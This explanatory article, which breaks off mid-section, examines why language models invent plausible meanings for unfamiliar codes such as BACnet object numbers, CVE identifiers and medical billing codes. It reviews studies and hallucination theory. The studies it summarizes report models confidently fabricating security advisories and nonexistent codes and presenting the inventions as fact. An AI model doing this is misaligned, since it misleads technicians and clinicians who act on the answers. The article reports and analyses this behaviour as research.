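# Why language models invent meanings for unfamiliar codes and object numbers, and what can be done about it

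## What happens when a model is given a code it has never seen?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people who look after buildings, networks and machines ask them technical questions. Many of those questions contain a code, which is a number or short string whose meaning is defined in a table called a registry. Examples include the fault code on a boiler's display, the address of a register in a controller, the diagnosis code on a hospital bill and the identifier of a software vulnerability. Some registries are public, some are for sale, and others are kept within the vendor or the one building they describe. When someone asks about a code whose registry was not in the model's training text, the model often gives a plausible but wrong meaning. How often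 this happens depends on the model and the kind of code.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Before the model processes a question, software splits the text into tokens, pieces of a few characters or digits each. The number 3012 may be a single token in one model and two in another, say 301 and 2. The model then uses this sequence to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more probable, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then computes the probabilities again. An answer of a hundred words takes more than a hundred rounds.

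The probabilities come from training. An automatic procedure runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Later training on example conversations turns the model into an assistant, which still writes one token at a time. The training distribution is the range of text used in training and how often each thing occurs in it. Input unlike anything in it is out-of-distribution. For codes, the term mostly means that the code's meaning never appeared in the training text.

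A trained language model has only its weights, which contain no table where it could look up a code such as 3012. If the training text linked a code to its meaning thousands of times, as it surely did for the web error 404 and "not found", the right words become very probable after the code. If the text made the link only once or never, the probabilities of the possible next tokens still add up to one, so they go to whatever usually follows in similar text, such as the name of a sensor, a unit or a setpoint. No step checks whether an entry for the code exists. The model can also generate an admission of ignorance, but this comes from the same computation, when those tokens happen to be more probable than a made-up meaning.

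A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its training or input. An invented meaning is a hallucination in which the model gives a meaning for a code without any basis for it. If a model calls 3012 an error counter without any basis, the meaning is invented even if the guess is correct.

### Object 3012

Control Solutions Minnesota's *2. Introduction to VP3-TM Remote Monitoring* describes a small box that monitors up to 100 data points in other machines and sends a text message when one of them crosses a limit. Some models use Modbus, an industrial protocol in which a master polls numbered slaves for the contents of numbered registers. Others use BACnet, a building automation protocol in which each device presents its data as objects with properties.

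Besides the data points the user sets up, the box has "virtual objects", extra numbers for reading the box's own faults and counters. Their registry is a short list in Control Solutions Minnesota's *Appendix G. Virtual Objects* (2019).

| Object number | Meaning | Present in |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2100 | Reliability (fault) code of objects 1 to 100 | Modbus and BACnet models |
| 2200 | Internal modem temperature, Celsius | Modbus and BACnet models |
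| 2201 | Internal modem temperature, Fahrenheit | Modbus and BACnet models |
| 3001–3247 | Missed responses, by slave ID on the serial line (RTU), when the box is master | Modbus models only |
| 4001–4020 | Missed responses, by device number on the Ethernet network (TCP) | Modbus models only |

Suppose a technician tells a chatbot that "object 3012 reads 47". The appendix gives only the range, but its layout leaves little doubt about what 3012 means. On a Modbus model acting as master, it counts the times slave 12 has failed to respond, in this case 47. According to Control Solutions Minnesota, such a count can mean that a device that used to work has failed or come off the network, so the technician should check slave 12.

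A model without the table might answer instead that 3012 is a Modbus register holding a temperature, currently 47 °C. (This is an illustration, not the recorded output of any model.) The answer is wrong but plausible. Modbus devices do keep temperatures in registers, a common numbering convention uses a leading 3 for registers that hold measurements, and 47 °C would be an unsurprising reading in a plant room. The answer would even have been nearly right for object 2200. A reader without the manual couldn't tell from the sentence that it was wrong, and the technician would start looking for a heat problem when the trouble is probably a cable.

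The form of the question makes the problem worse. "Object 3012 reads 47" is structured data, laid out in fields like a packet, a log line or a table row. In running prose, the surrounding words often narrow down what an unfamiliar term can mean, but here there are just two numbers and no unit.

### What a rule, a standard and a vendor each supply

Some of a code's meaning may be recoverable without its registry, though the amount varies. For example, a BACnet object identifier is a single number, but anyone can calculate one part of its meaning, a public standard may define another, and only a vendor or site can explain the rest.

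Calculation comes first. The identifier is a 32-bit number, and the layout appears in the OPC Foundation's *10.2 DataTypes derived from OPC UA Built-In types*, part of a specification that maps BACnet onto another industrial standard. The top 10 bits hold the object type. The other 22 hold the instance number, which tells apart objects of the same type in one device. Since 22 bits can express 4,194,304 different values,

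identifier = type × 4,194,304 + instance.

The specification uses binary input 15 as an example. Binary inputs are type 3, so the identifier is 3 × 4,194,304 + 15, or 12,582,927, which the specification prints in hexadecimal as 00C0000F. The same rule decodes the identifier 838860817. Dividing it by 4,194,304 gives 200 with a remainder of 17, so it is type 200, instance 17. The rule works for all four billion or so possible identifiers, so a model that has learned it and divides correctly can decode an identifier that was not in its training data.

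Division cannot reveal what type 200 is. ASHRAE, the American engineering society that maintains BACnet, assigns the standard type numbers, and the OPC Foundation's *10.4.21 BACnetObjectTypeEnum* lists those from 0 to 54. For example, analog input is 0, device is 8, schedule is 17 and lighting output is 54. These numbers are public, but one has to remember them or look them up. Type 200 is not on the list and will not be added, because ASHRAE reserves only types 0 to 127 and leaves 128 to 1023 to others, according to *Object and Property Identifiers*, a documentation page for the BACnet software library BACpypes3. The public standard therefore does not define type 200 or any of the others in that range, which covers 896 of the 1,024 possible types.

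For those 896, the number alone cannot determine the meaning. Two manufacturers can use type 200 for quite different things, so one also has to know whose device it is. ASHRAE gives every manufacturer a vendor identifier, which is used to identify proprietary extensions to the protocol, according to the OPC Foundation's *7.3.3.11 Variable Vendor_Identifier*. *BACnet or “BADnet”?*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, cites a count of 1,539 official manufacturers. Not all of them will have defined their own types, and some of those that have publish their tables.

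In BACnet, vendors can define their own properties, the individual data fields inside an object, using numbers from 512 to 4,194,303. The *BACnet Protocol Implementation Conformance Statement* (2024) from the German firm Beckhoff defines fourteen of them, numbered 512 to 525. Property 516 reports how the controller is handling the data it saves to permanent storage, and a value of 3 means "ready". On another maker's controller, 516 may have a different meaning or may be undefined.

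What an object number refers to can depend on the site as well as the vendor. Control Solutions Minnesota's *14. CSV File Import/Export* explains that when a user loads a list of data points into the text messenger from a spreadsheet, the software can number the objects in file order and name each one "Object n". Object 37 is then the thirty-seventh object in that spreadsheet. Virtual object 2037 holds the fault code of object 37. The manual gives the type of value, but only the spreadsheet shows which pump or tank it concerns. Similarly, we can use the manual to trace our object 3012 to slave 12, but only the people at the site can say whether slave 12 is a chiller or an electricity meter.

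A model can therefore misinterpret 838860817 in more than one way. It may make an arithmetic error in the division, or it may decode type 200 correctly and then invent a meaning for it, such as "zone temperature controller".

Conventional software can leave an unfamiliar code uninterpreted. BAC0, a Python tool for BACnet networks, can read a proprietary object by its number, but according to BAC0's *Proprietary Objects*, the vendor's names work only after the user has imported the vendor's definitions. Without those definitions, writing to a proprietary property can produce an error message. The OPC Foundation's *7 OPC UA ObjectTypes representing BACnet object types* includes a type named BACnetObjectTypeUnknown for objects that the specification does not cover. A language model has no separate path built in for unknown codes, so type 200 and type 8 go through the same prediction process.

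### Four reasons why a code may be unfamiliar

Object 3012 is public but rare. The manual is on the open web, so the page may well have been in the training text of current models, once or several times, but the models may not have retained much of it. The appendix prints only the first and last numbers of the range, and 3012 is neither, so a model would have had to retain the range, the product it belongs to and how to count within it.

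Other codes are private, such as those in the spreadsheet behind object 37 or in a table of proprietary types that a vendor shows only to its installers. A model can't learn these from public text unless somebody has put them online.

A third possibility is that the code was created after the model's training ended, since public registries grow. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (Manzella and Hastings, 2026) lists 60 standard BACnet object types, while the list that stops at 54 has 53 in use. BACnet's addenda page shows that two new types, Color and Color Temperature, were approved in January 2022, and revisions to the standard continued into 2025. A draft addendum by ASHRAE (2026) describes a further type, Group Command. A model whose training ended before ASHRAE assigned a number to a new type cannot have learned that number.

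Registries also lose codes over time, so a model that learned mostly from older documents may give a meaning that used to be right. For example, ASHRAE approved removing the standard's clause on network security in 2019, and the OPC Foundation's list marks type 38, network-security, as removed.

Finally, the code may not exist. Type 31 in the same list is unassigned, though it looks just as plausible as its neighbors, access door (30) and access credential (32). The text messenger's manual lists nothing between 2100 and 2200. Unlike a rare, private or new code, object 2150 therefore has no meaning to find, and the only right answer is that the manual doesn't list it. Whether a code exists can also depend on the hardware. On a BACnet model of the messenger, the list of virtual objects has no 3000s, so virtual object 3012 doesn't exist there.

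The number alone does not show which of these situations applies. A technician cannot tell from "type 200" whether the vendor published its table, and the digits give a model no more information.

### Why "never seen" is hard to prove

Showing that a code was out-of-distribution for a given model requires searching the model's training text, which the developers of most leading models keep secret. Searching the public web is a poor substitute, because pages disappear and developers also train on material they license or produce themselves. The model's answers cannot settle the question either, since a correct answer may be a good guess and a wrong one may come from a model that was trained on the right page but retained nothing from it. A few developers publish all their training text, but even then a search for "3012" would miss a manual that prints only "3001-3247".

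It is easier to show that a model has never seen a private table, but some doubt remains because point lists and configuration files sometimes become public, for instance when an installer pastes one into a forum to ask for help. The strongest case is a table that somebody makes up after the model's training has ended, with meanings assigned at random, since earlier text could contain those pairings only by chance. A test with such a table is therefore better evidence about unseen codes than a test with an obscure public one, where failure may reflect poor recall of something that was in the training data.

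Even for a made-up table, only the link between each number and its meaning in that table is missing from the training text. The digits 3012 occur in any large body of text, as a price, a part number or a street address, and "object 3012 reads 47" resembles many lines in manuals and logs.

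## How often do models invent a meaning for a code?

The measured rates vary widely. In one test, most of the models supplied a meaning for every fake code. In another, the best model made up about one code in nine. Nearly all the measurements come from medicine and computer security, where researchers can check each answer against an official registry.

In a reading test, the model receives a code and has to give its meaning, which is what a technician wants when asking about object 3012. In a writing test, the model receives a meaning, such as a diagnosis in a doctor's note, and has to give the code. Writing tests are only indirect evidence about invented meanings, because they count how often a model produces a number that isn't in the registry. A model could do badly at that and still read codes well, or the reverse.

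Fake codes make the cleanest reading test, since any meaning that a model gives for one is invented.

### From code to meaning

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers are public numbers for software vulnerabilities, each made up of a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2016-3722 refers to a flaw in the Jenkins automation software that let a user with several accounts block logins by editing a "full name" field. Apart from the year, the number contains no information about the flaw, so a model can give its meaning only if training linked the number to the flaw.

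In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE identifiers and 100 fake ones between April and June 2024. They picked the real ones at random from GitHub's database of security advisories. They generated the fakes with a script that followed the CVE format, and discarded any that appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database. The prompt asked for the fields of an advisory, including a title, the affected product and version, a severity level, a publication date and a description. One evaluator judged whether each advisory was believable, and passed 96 of the advisories for real identifiers and 97 of those for fake ones.

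Abdullah and colleagues call the advisories that passed "reliable", but few were true. An advisory could pass by being consistent and credible, even if it was false. When the evaluator compared ChatGPT's descriptions of the real vulnerabilities with the published ones, 95 were totally different, three quite different and two somewhat different. ChatGPT therefore did hardly better on real identifiers than on fake ones. The real identifiers were drawn at random from a large database, so most were probably obscure, and the result has little bearing on famous vulnerabilities that thousands of articles discuss.

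The design pushed ChatGPT towards these answers. The prompt asked for the labelled fields "without other text", which left no obvious place for a warning, and didn't mention that an identifier might not exist. ChatGPT could still have written "unknown" in the fields, but the 97% is best read as the rate at which it filled in a form convincingly. It might have expressed more doubt if asked an open question. The study also relied on one evaluator. This weakens the believability scores, which depend on taste, more than the comparison with the published advisories, where 95 of 100 fell into the most extreme category.

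The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether each fake identifier was real or fake, and it did not identify any of the 100 as fake. An instruction to fill in fields can't explain this result unless the question included a similar one. The paper doesn't include the question's wording or ChatGPT's answers about the real identifiers. If ChatGPT called those real too, it may have been giving the same answer to everything, and users couldn't rely on that answer to distinguish real identifiers from fake ones.

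In an earlier test, *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, Lee and Lindsey (2024) used the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose codes hospitals use to record diagnoses and send bills. They altered real codes, for instance by changing the last character, and mixed the fakes into lists of genuine ones. They asked eight models, all tested in January 2024 according to the paper, to label only the real codes, so a model could pass by leaving the fakes out.

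Seven of the eight models scored zero, meaning they never skipped a fake code. GPT-4 scored 0.36. Meditron's zero is uninformative because the model, which was trained on medical text, often produced much the same irrelevant text whatever the prompt. Lee and Lindsey do not give the number of fake codes, but most of the scores are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests there were only eleven. If GPT-4 skipped four of eleven, its true rate could be anywhere between about 11% and 69%, and a model that normally skips one fake in five could score zero by chance.

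When the researchers instead asked the models to point out the fakes, every model except Meditron found some, between 18% and 45% of them. Six of these models had given labels to all the fakes under the other instruction. The new wording may have brought out an ability the models already had, but the paper contains no count of real codes that they wrongly called fake, and a model that marks codes at random will also catch some fakes.

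The models also made errors on genuine codes. Lee and Lindsey presented these codes either as runs of neighbouring codes from one chapter of the ICD or as shuffled lists from many chapters, and compared the wording of each model's labels with the official names. The models did much better on the ordered lists, where each code's neighbours narrow down the subject. "Object 3012 reads 47" has no such context, so the shuffled lists are closer to the technician's case.

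The paper's appendix includes answers to a shuffled list of twenty codes. For C40.22, GPT-4 gave a cancer of the short bones of the left leg and GPT-3.5 gave a cancer of the liver. For S36.241S, GPT-4 gave an injury to the ileum, part of the small intestine, and GPT-3.5 gave a broken heel bone. At least one answer in each pair must be wrong, but both read like entries from the real registry. GPT-3.5's response began with a remark that such predictions are challenging without context, but it still labelled the codes. Another model, MedLLaMA2, merged all twenty codes into a story about one patient with a head injury and seizures.

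The two reading tests show that chatbots of early 2024 readily supplied meanings for fake public codes, even when told to skip them. The tests don't measure how often the models people use today do this.

### From meaning to code

Newer figures exist for writing codes. The main early study, *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024), gave models the official descriptions of more than 27,000 medical billing codes. The best model, GPT-4, returned the exact code for 34% to 50% of them, depending on the registry. Most of its wrong answers were real codes for something else. In ICD-10-CM, the current US diagnosis registry, 18.5% of its wrong codes did not exist, or about 12% of all its answers there. Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), included a caution that models might do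 worse outside this artificial task.

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a collection of 272 real hospital discharge summaries, 68 of which formed the test set. The models had to attach identifiers from SNOMED CT, a large registry of medical concepts, to the phrases in each summary. In one setting, the researchers marked the phrases in advance. In two others, the model had to find the phrases itself, quoting them in one and giving their exact character positions in the other. A final setting added retrieval, which fetches possible answers from an outside source and places them in the model's input.

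The table shows what share of the resulting codes was missing from the March 2025 US release of SNOMED CT. The first figure in each cell counts every code the model wrote, including repeats, and the second counts each distinct code once.

| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases marked in advance | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| Model quotes the phrases | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
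| Model gives character positions | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

Without retrieval, about 11% to 19% of all the codes the models wrote did not exist in the registry. Counting each distinct code only once, the share was about 19% to 55%. The second range is higher because the models repeated real codes more than invented ones. Suppose a model writes the correct code for high blood pressure fifty times and ten different invented codes once each. Only 10 of its 60 codes are invented, or 17%, but 10 of its 11 distinct codes are, or 91%. The share of all codes is more useful for estimating how many entries in a file will be bad, while the share of distinct codes gives a better idea of how much of the registry the model can reproduce. The paper's introduction uses distinct codes when it puts invalid codes at 20% to 55%.

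This count requires no judgment, since a code is either in the release or not. It includes some codes that exist in other coding systems. GPT-5.2 often wrote codes from LOINC, a registry of laboratory tests and measurements, despite the instruction to use SNOMED CT. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, it sometimes gave the correct LOINC code, 787-2, and sometimes 33728-7, the LOINC code for the maximum dimension of a tumor. The two Claude models more often produced numbers that only looked like SNOMED CT identifiers. All three models also wrote retired codes, which made up 3.6% to 4.7% of their distinct codes without retrieval.

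The last digit of a SNOMED CT identifier is a check digit, which must match a calculation on the digits before it. According to Born and colleagues, more than 99% of the nonexistent codes were malformed in most settings because their check digit was wrong. (The figure in the paper's conclusion, about a third of the erroneous codes, does not fit its own tables.) A last digit chosen at random would be right about one time in ten, so the models did worse than chance. One possible reason is that many of the invented codes are real ones with a digit or two wrong, which is the kind of error check digits are designed to catch, but the researchers did not test this. Object numbers and register addresses have no check digit, so if a model writes 3013 instead of 3012, the mistake can't be detected from the number alone.

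The prompts may have forced some of these errors, since two of the three without retrieval gave the model no way to say that it lacked a code. The third, which asked for character positions, told the model to write 000000000 when uncertain, and it is unclear from the paper whether that placeholder counted as a nonexistent code. If it did, it could have inflated the nonexistent share of all codes, but it could hardly have affected the share of distinct codes, where it counts only once. With that prompt, 42% of Opus's distinct codes and 55% of Sonnet's did not exist, so offering a placeholder did not stop either model from inventing codes.

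Letting the models choose which phrases to code may have reduced invention a little. All three invented fewer codes this way than when they had to code every phrase on a list, perhaps because they skipped some of the hard ones. The lack of a right answer does not explain all the remaining inventions. For each model and setting, at least half of the hundred phrases that most often received nonexistent codes had a valid code in the answer key, even when the model had chosen the phrases itself.

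These rates are for models answering from their weights, without access to a registry. The prompts allowed only a few words of reasoning because trials on a small sample had suggested that longer reasoning lowered accuracy. An assistant that can consult a registry may perform quite differently.

ChatGPT appeared to be much better at writing CVE identifiers than at interpreting them. When Abdullah and colleagues gave it 100 real advisories and asked for the identifiers, it got 94 right, but it could describe almost none of the same vulnerabilities from their identifiers. A detailed description may be easier to connect to a number than the number is to a description. ChatGPT may also have simply copied some of the answers, since the sample advisory in the paper has its identifier in the first line and the researchers do not mention removing that line before the test.

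In another test in the same paper, ChatGPT could not have found a right answer by copying. The researchers gave it the advisories it had written for the fake identifiers and asked which CVE each one described. It gave an identifier every time, though none could be correct because the vulnerabilities were fictitious. Ten of the hundred identifiers it gave existed. When given the advisories it had written for real identifiers, it returned the original number once in a hundred attempts.

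### What the Born study can say about accuracy

With the phrases marked in advance, about 45 of every 100 codes that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote matched the answer key, 14 did not exist, and 41 were real codes that differed from the key. Looking up each code in the registry would catch the 14 but not the 41, because those codes exist.

The 41 are much less certain than the 14, however, because of where the answer key came from. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, a company that sells medical language software, and one of them also works for a university. They relabeled the notes with the company's own product, used a small Claude model to remove labels it classified as wrong, and merged the result with the original annotations. The product then scored 88% on the test, against 45% for the best language model. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is unfair and gray out their product's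 scores. Language models also lose points for choices that another annotator might accept, such as a slightly broader concept. The commercial interest therefore weakens the claim that specialized software is far more accurate. It has little effect on the count of nonexistent codes, which anyone with the models' output and the SNOMED CT release could repeat.

The same problem affects the results with retrieval. Here the model first picked out phrases without coding them. A search then found the five SNOMED CT concepts whose names most resembled each phrase, and the model chose one or wrote the placeholder. Nonexistent codes almost disappeared, as Opus and Sonnet produced one each and GPT-5.2 produced none. But compared with when the models quoted phrases and supplied codes unaided, precision, the share of the model's answers that agree with the key, fell from 68–72% to 16–20%. Recall, the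 share of the key's entries that the model found, also fell, from 55% to 25% for Opus.

Retrieval appears to have replaced invented codes with real but wrong ones, though some of those may have been near misses. On a looser score that gives partial credit for related concepts, the models reached 41% to 45% with retrieval, compared with 17% to 27% when they quoted phrases without it. The low precision might reflect a crude search as much as any difficulty in choosing, because the model could not choose the right concept if it was not among the five candidates. The paper doesn't report how often that happened, so it is unclear from the experiment which step went wrong.

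### Does it help if the concept is common?

Born and colleagues found almost no relation between how frequent a concept was and how often models answered it with a nonexistent code. One would expect fewer invented codes for common concepts, since models have probably seen their codes more often, but the correlation was only −0.04, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The sample was large enough to make this statistically significant, but frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. Models invented codes slightly more often for specific concepts, those deep in the registry's hierarchy, than for general ones, with a correlation of 0.09.

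However, Soroush and colleagues found that models matched codes better the more often the codes appeared in the hospital's records. In Lee and Lindsey's reading tests, the better models also made most of their errors on rare codes.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the studies measured different things. Soroush and colleagues measured whether the code was right, whereas the near-zero correlation concerns whether the code existed, and a model can give a real code that is wrong for a rare concept. Soroush and colleagues also used the logarithm of the frequency, which keeps a few extremely common codes from dominating the calculation. Born and colleagues don't mention doing this.

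Neither study could count how often codes appeared in the models' training text. The near-zero correlation is based on how often concepts appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries, but a concept can be common in hospitals while its code rarely appears in public writing. The phrases that most often received invented codes were mainly abbreviations for ordinary blood measurements, such as MCV and RDW, which doctors write every day without a SNOMED CT number. Something similar could happen in building control, where supply air temperature is among the most familiar quantities, but its familiarity doesn't help a model identify the register that holds it in a particular controller.

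### Industrial codes and current models

None of the figures above concerns an industrial protocol. A search in October 2026 found no published test that asked a 2026 model for the meaning of fake or private object numbers, register addresses or fault codes. There is therefore no measured rate of invented answers to the question about object 3012, and the medical and security results can only suggest that the risk is serious.

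Recent work covers related problems. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a computer security survey, says that models present fabricated CVEs as confidently as genuine analysis. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, found that large open-weight models invented answers to 61% of requests involving nonexistent software packages, features and protocols, and small ones to 88%, but these requests used names rather than numbers. Models therefore still invent answers about fictitious technical terms, but whether current models do the same with a bare number is an open question.

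Two studies gave a model real protocol traffic. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026), the input includes Modbus function codes, which specify the type of operation a message requests. The model helps detect attacks, so the results do not show whether it can identify what a given register holds. *Decoding BACnet Packets* (Sharma, Oba and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing this, with a tool that explains BACnet packets in plain language. However, the tool gives the model context from a mapping database, so the study does not measure how the model would explain the packets without it.

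The closest recent study from industry is *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. They report that a model answering questions about building sensor data interpreted abbreviations such as MAT (mixed air temperature) and EWT (entering water temperature) differently from one session to the next, and that the resulting diagnoses often referred to the wrong component. They observed this in a working system and give no rate for it. In their experiments, they compared GPT-5's ordinary answers with answers to prompts that included extra information, such as a registry of the data. The answers with the registry won all 100 comparisons, but GPT-5 was the judge and had no table of correct answers. Freeman and colleagues concede that a better verdict does not necessarily mean a correct answer,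 so the 100 wins do not show how often GPT-5 had misread the data without the registry.

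## Why can the meaning of a code not be worked out from similar codes?

Most code assignments in a registry are arbitrary. A vendor who assigned BACnet type 200 to a damper could just as well have assigned it to a pump without changing types 199 and 201. Knowing what those two types mean therefore doesn't reveal what type 200 means. A language model can give the right meaning only if it learned to link the number to that meaning in training, or if it guesses correctly by luck.

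*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls facts of this kind arbitrary and gives the example of what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It contrasts them with systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523. A model can get that inequality right without having seen it, because it can learn the rule for comparing numbers from other examples.

A systematic division of the identifier 838860817 gives type 200, but the vendor's meaning for that type is arbitrary.

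### Codes with some structure

Many codes fall between these extremes. In the US diagnosis registry, codes that begin with C are cancers and codes that begin with S are injuries. The wrong answers in Lee and Lindsey's test fit this pattern. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both gave a cancer for C40.22 and an injury for S36.241S, but they disagreed about which cancer and which injury. A model can choose the right category but the wrong meaning within it, even on a shuffled list, where neighbouring codes don't help.

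The text messenger's manual has a different structure. Its maker arbitrarily put missed responses in the 3000s, but subtracting 3000 from a code in that range gives the slave's number. A model that has retained only that the 3000s concern communication failures, and not this rule, might still name the wrong slave.

A code's structure improves the odds of guessing its meaning, but the guess can still be very unreliable. If the structure narrows 10,000 possible meanings to 40, a random guess among those 40 is wrong 97.5% of the time. The wrong answers may also be harder to spot because they concern the right subject.

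Kalai and Vempala leave such patterns out of their main argument. They exclude people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model could learn the habit. They also list facts that are mildly systematic as a limitation of their work. Their results therefore apply best to codes like type 200, and less well to diagnosis codes.

### Why producing answers is at least as hard as judging them

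*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts with a task that looks easier than giving a code's meaning. The model is shown a statement, such as "type 200 is a damper", and asked whether it is valid. Half the statements are true and drawn the same way as the training text, and the rest are plausible falsehoods picked at random.

This test works on any language model, because a model gives every statement some probability of being generated. The researchers count a statement as accepted if its probability is above a cutoff of 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, and as rejected otherwise. Suppose there are 1,000 possible false statements and ten true ones. The cutoff is then 0.1%, and the model can fail by accepting a false statement or by rejecting a true one.

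The model may accept false statements. It generates each of these with a probability above 0.1%, so if it accepts 50 of them, they make up more than 5% of what it generates.

It may also reject true statements. Suppose these make up 20% of the training text and accepted statements make up the other 80%. The proof now requires calibration, which here means that accepted statements make up the same share of the model's output as of the training text. Accepted statements are then 80% of the output, and rejected statements are 20%. There are at most ten rejected true statements, each with a probability of at most 0.1%, so together they make up at most 1% of the output. At least 19% of the output therefore consists of rejected false statements.

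In total, at least 24% of the model's output is false. The general result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − (true statements ÷ false statements) − miscalibration.

In the example, the model misjudges 20% of the true half of the test and 5% of the false half, or 12.5% overall. Doubling that and subtracting 1% gives 24% again. A calibrated model that often fails to tell true statements from false ones must therefore generate many false statements. If a code's meaning is arbitrary and missing from the training text, the model has no way to tell the true statement about it from the false ones, so misjudgments are unavoidable.

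### Counting the codes that appear once

Turning this into a rate requires knowing how much the training text leaves out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate that amount from the text alone, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose the training text mentions codes together with their meanings 1,000 times, and 200 of the codes appear exactly once. If we hide one of these mentions at random, there is a 200 in 1,000, or 20%, chance that its code appears nowhere else in the text. A new mention from the same source is nearly equivalent to the hidden one, so about 20% of new mentions will be of codes that the text does not contain.

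The 20% is a share of mentions rather than of codes. If the other 800 mentions cover only 100 codes, two thirds of the codes in the text appear once, but the estimate is still 20%.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. They define arbitrary facts by assuming that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The model may also answer "I don't know", which doesn't count as an error. They then prove that, with at least 99% probability,

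error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration,

where N is the number of training examples and W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. Their example is birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect a model fresh from its initial training to get at least 20% wrong. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the term with W subtracts only about half a percentage point.

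The term with N allows for chance, and it shrinks as N grows. For the 1,000 mentions in the example above, it is about 240 percentage points, so the formula guarantees nothing there and 20% is only an estimate. The term falls to 12 points for a million mentions and to half a point for a billion.

The bound cannot be made much stronger, because Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated program that produces false statements at no more than about the singleton rate. The program repeats the facts it has seen and fills in the rest at random, in the right proportions.

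Models can still make errors when the singleton rate is low. Kalai and Vempala expect article titles to appear several times in the training text, since authors and indexes list them repeatedly, and suggest that models invent references for other reasons, such as limited capacity. Models could also get well-documented codes wrong for such reasons. Vendor tables are more likely to appear only once, partly because developers remove duplicate pages from training text, so a manual copied to ten distributors' websites may count once. Born and colleagues found a weak frequency effect in hospital notes, but this doesn't test the theory, which concerns training text.

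In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction with models simple enough to control completely. Each model chose the next item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%, roughly in a straight line. The theory allows the share of false statements to be lower than the share of facts that appeared once because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

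They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. Repeating as few as 5% of the examples cut false statements by up to 40%. These experiments support the theory's account of what causes the errors, but they used film facts and biographies rather than codes. Judging by their initials and affiliations, the paper's two listed reviewers also appear to be Kalai and Vempala.

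### What calibration contributes

Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In this theory, it means that the model generates statements roughly as often as they occur in the training text. Initial training pushes models towards this because it optimizes their predictions of that text. If a model gave accepted statements, as a group, too much or too little probability, adjusting the total would improve those predictions.

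Later training can make a model less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, which were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. An assistant that is not calibrated can make fewer errors than the bound would otherwise require. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but is badly miscalibrated. The same paper describes a more useful program, which answers from a database or with a calculator and says "I don't know" when neither applies. Whether real assistants become more like this program depends partly on whether scoring rules reward guessing.

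### Questions about private codes

The 20% estimate assumes that new questions come from the same source as the training text. This assumption fails for a technician who asks only about a private table. None of the table's meanings are in the training text, so the unseen share is 100%, whatever the singleton rate. If half of all questions concern private tables and the other half resemble the training text, the unseen share is 50% plus half of 20%, or 60%. For people who ask only about famous codes such as 404, the unseen share is close to zero.

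Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume that training examples and users' questions come from the same distribution, and that error rates may be even higher when they don't. They also list distribution shift among the causes of error. For example, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in training text, which may cause some models to answer it wrongly. They don't derive a separate bound for such cases.

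Kalai and Vempala likewise write that out-of-distribution prompts can produce many more hallucinations. Their example is a prompt that begins to list the names of fifteen elves from an invented place. Such a prompt may have no true completion, just as object 2150 has no true meaning.

Another reason the original framework fits private codes poorly is that it counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it, as Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation*. A point list that never leaves a building isn't part of any such source, so even a correct guess about one of its numbers would count as a hallucination.

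The problem with private codes can be explained without the theorem. If a meaning is absent from the training text and unrelated to anything in it, no method of training on that text can recover it. The model can abstain instead of guessing, so even if every meaning is unseen, it won't necessarily invent every answer. Some private tables may follow numbering habits that many installers share, and guesses about those codes could do better than chance.

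### Objections to the theory

The original proof relies heavily on calibration, which further training weakens in the chatbots people use. Under the same assumptions about facts, Das and Srivastava prove that a model very likely hallucinates, calibrated or not, if it gives some probability to statements outside its training text. They call this property innovation, and a model without it can only repeat what it has read.

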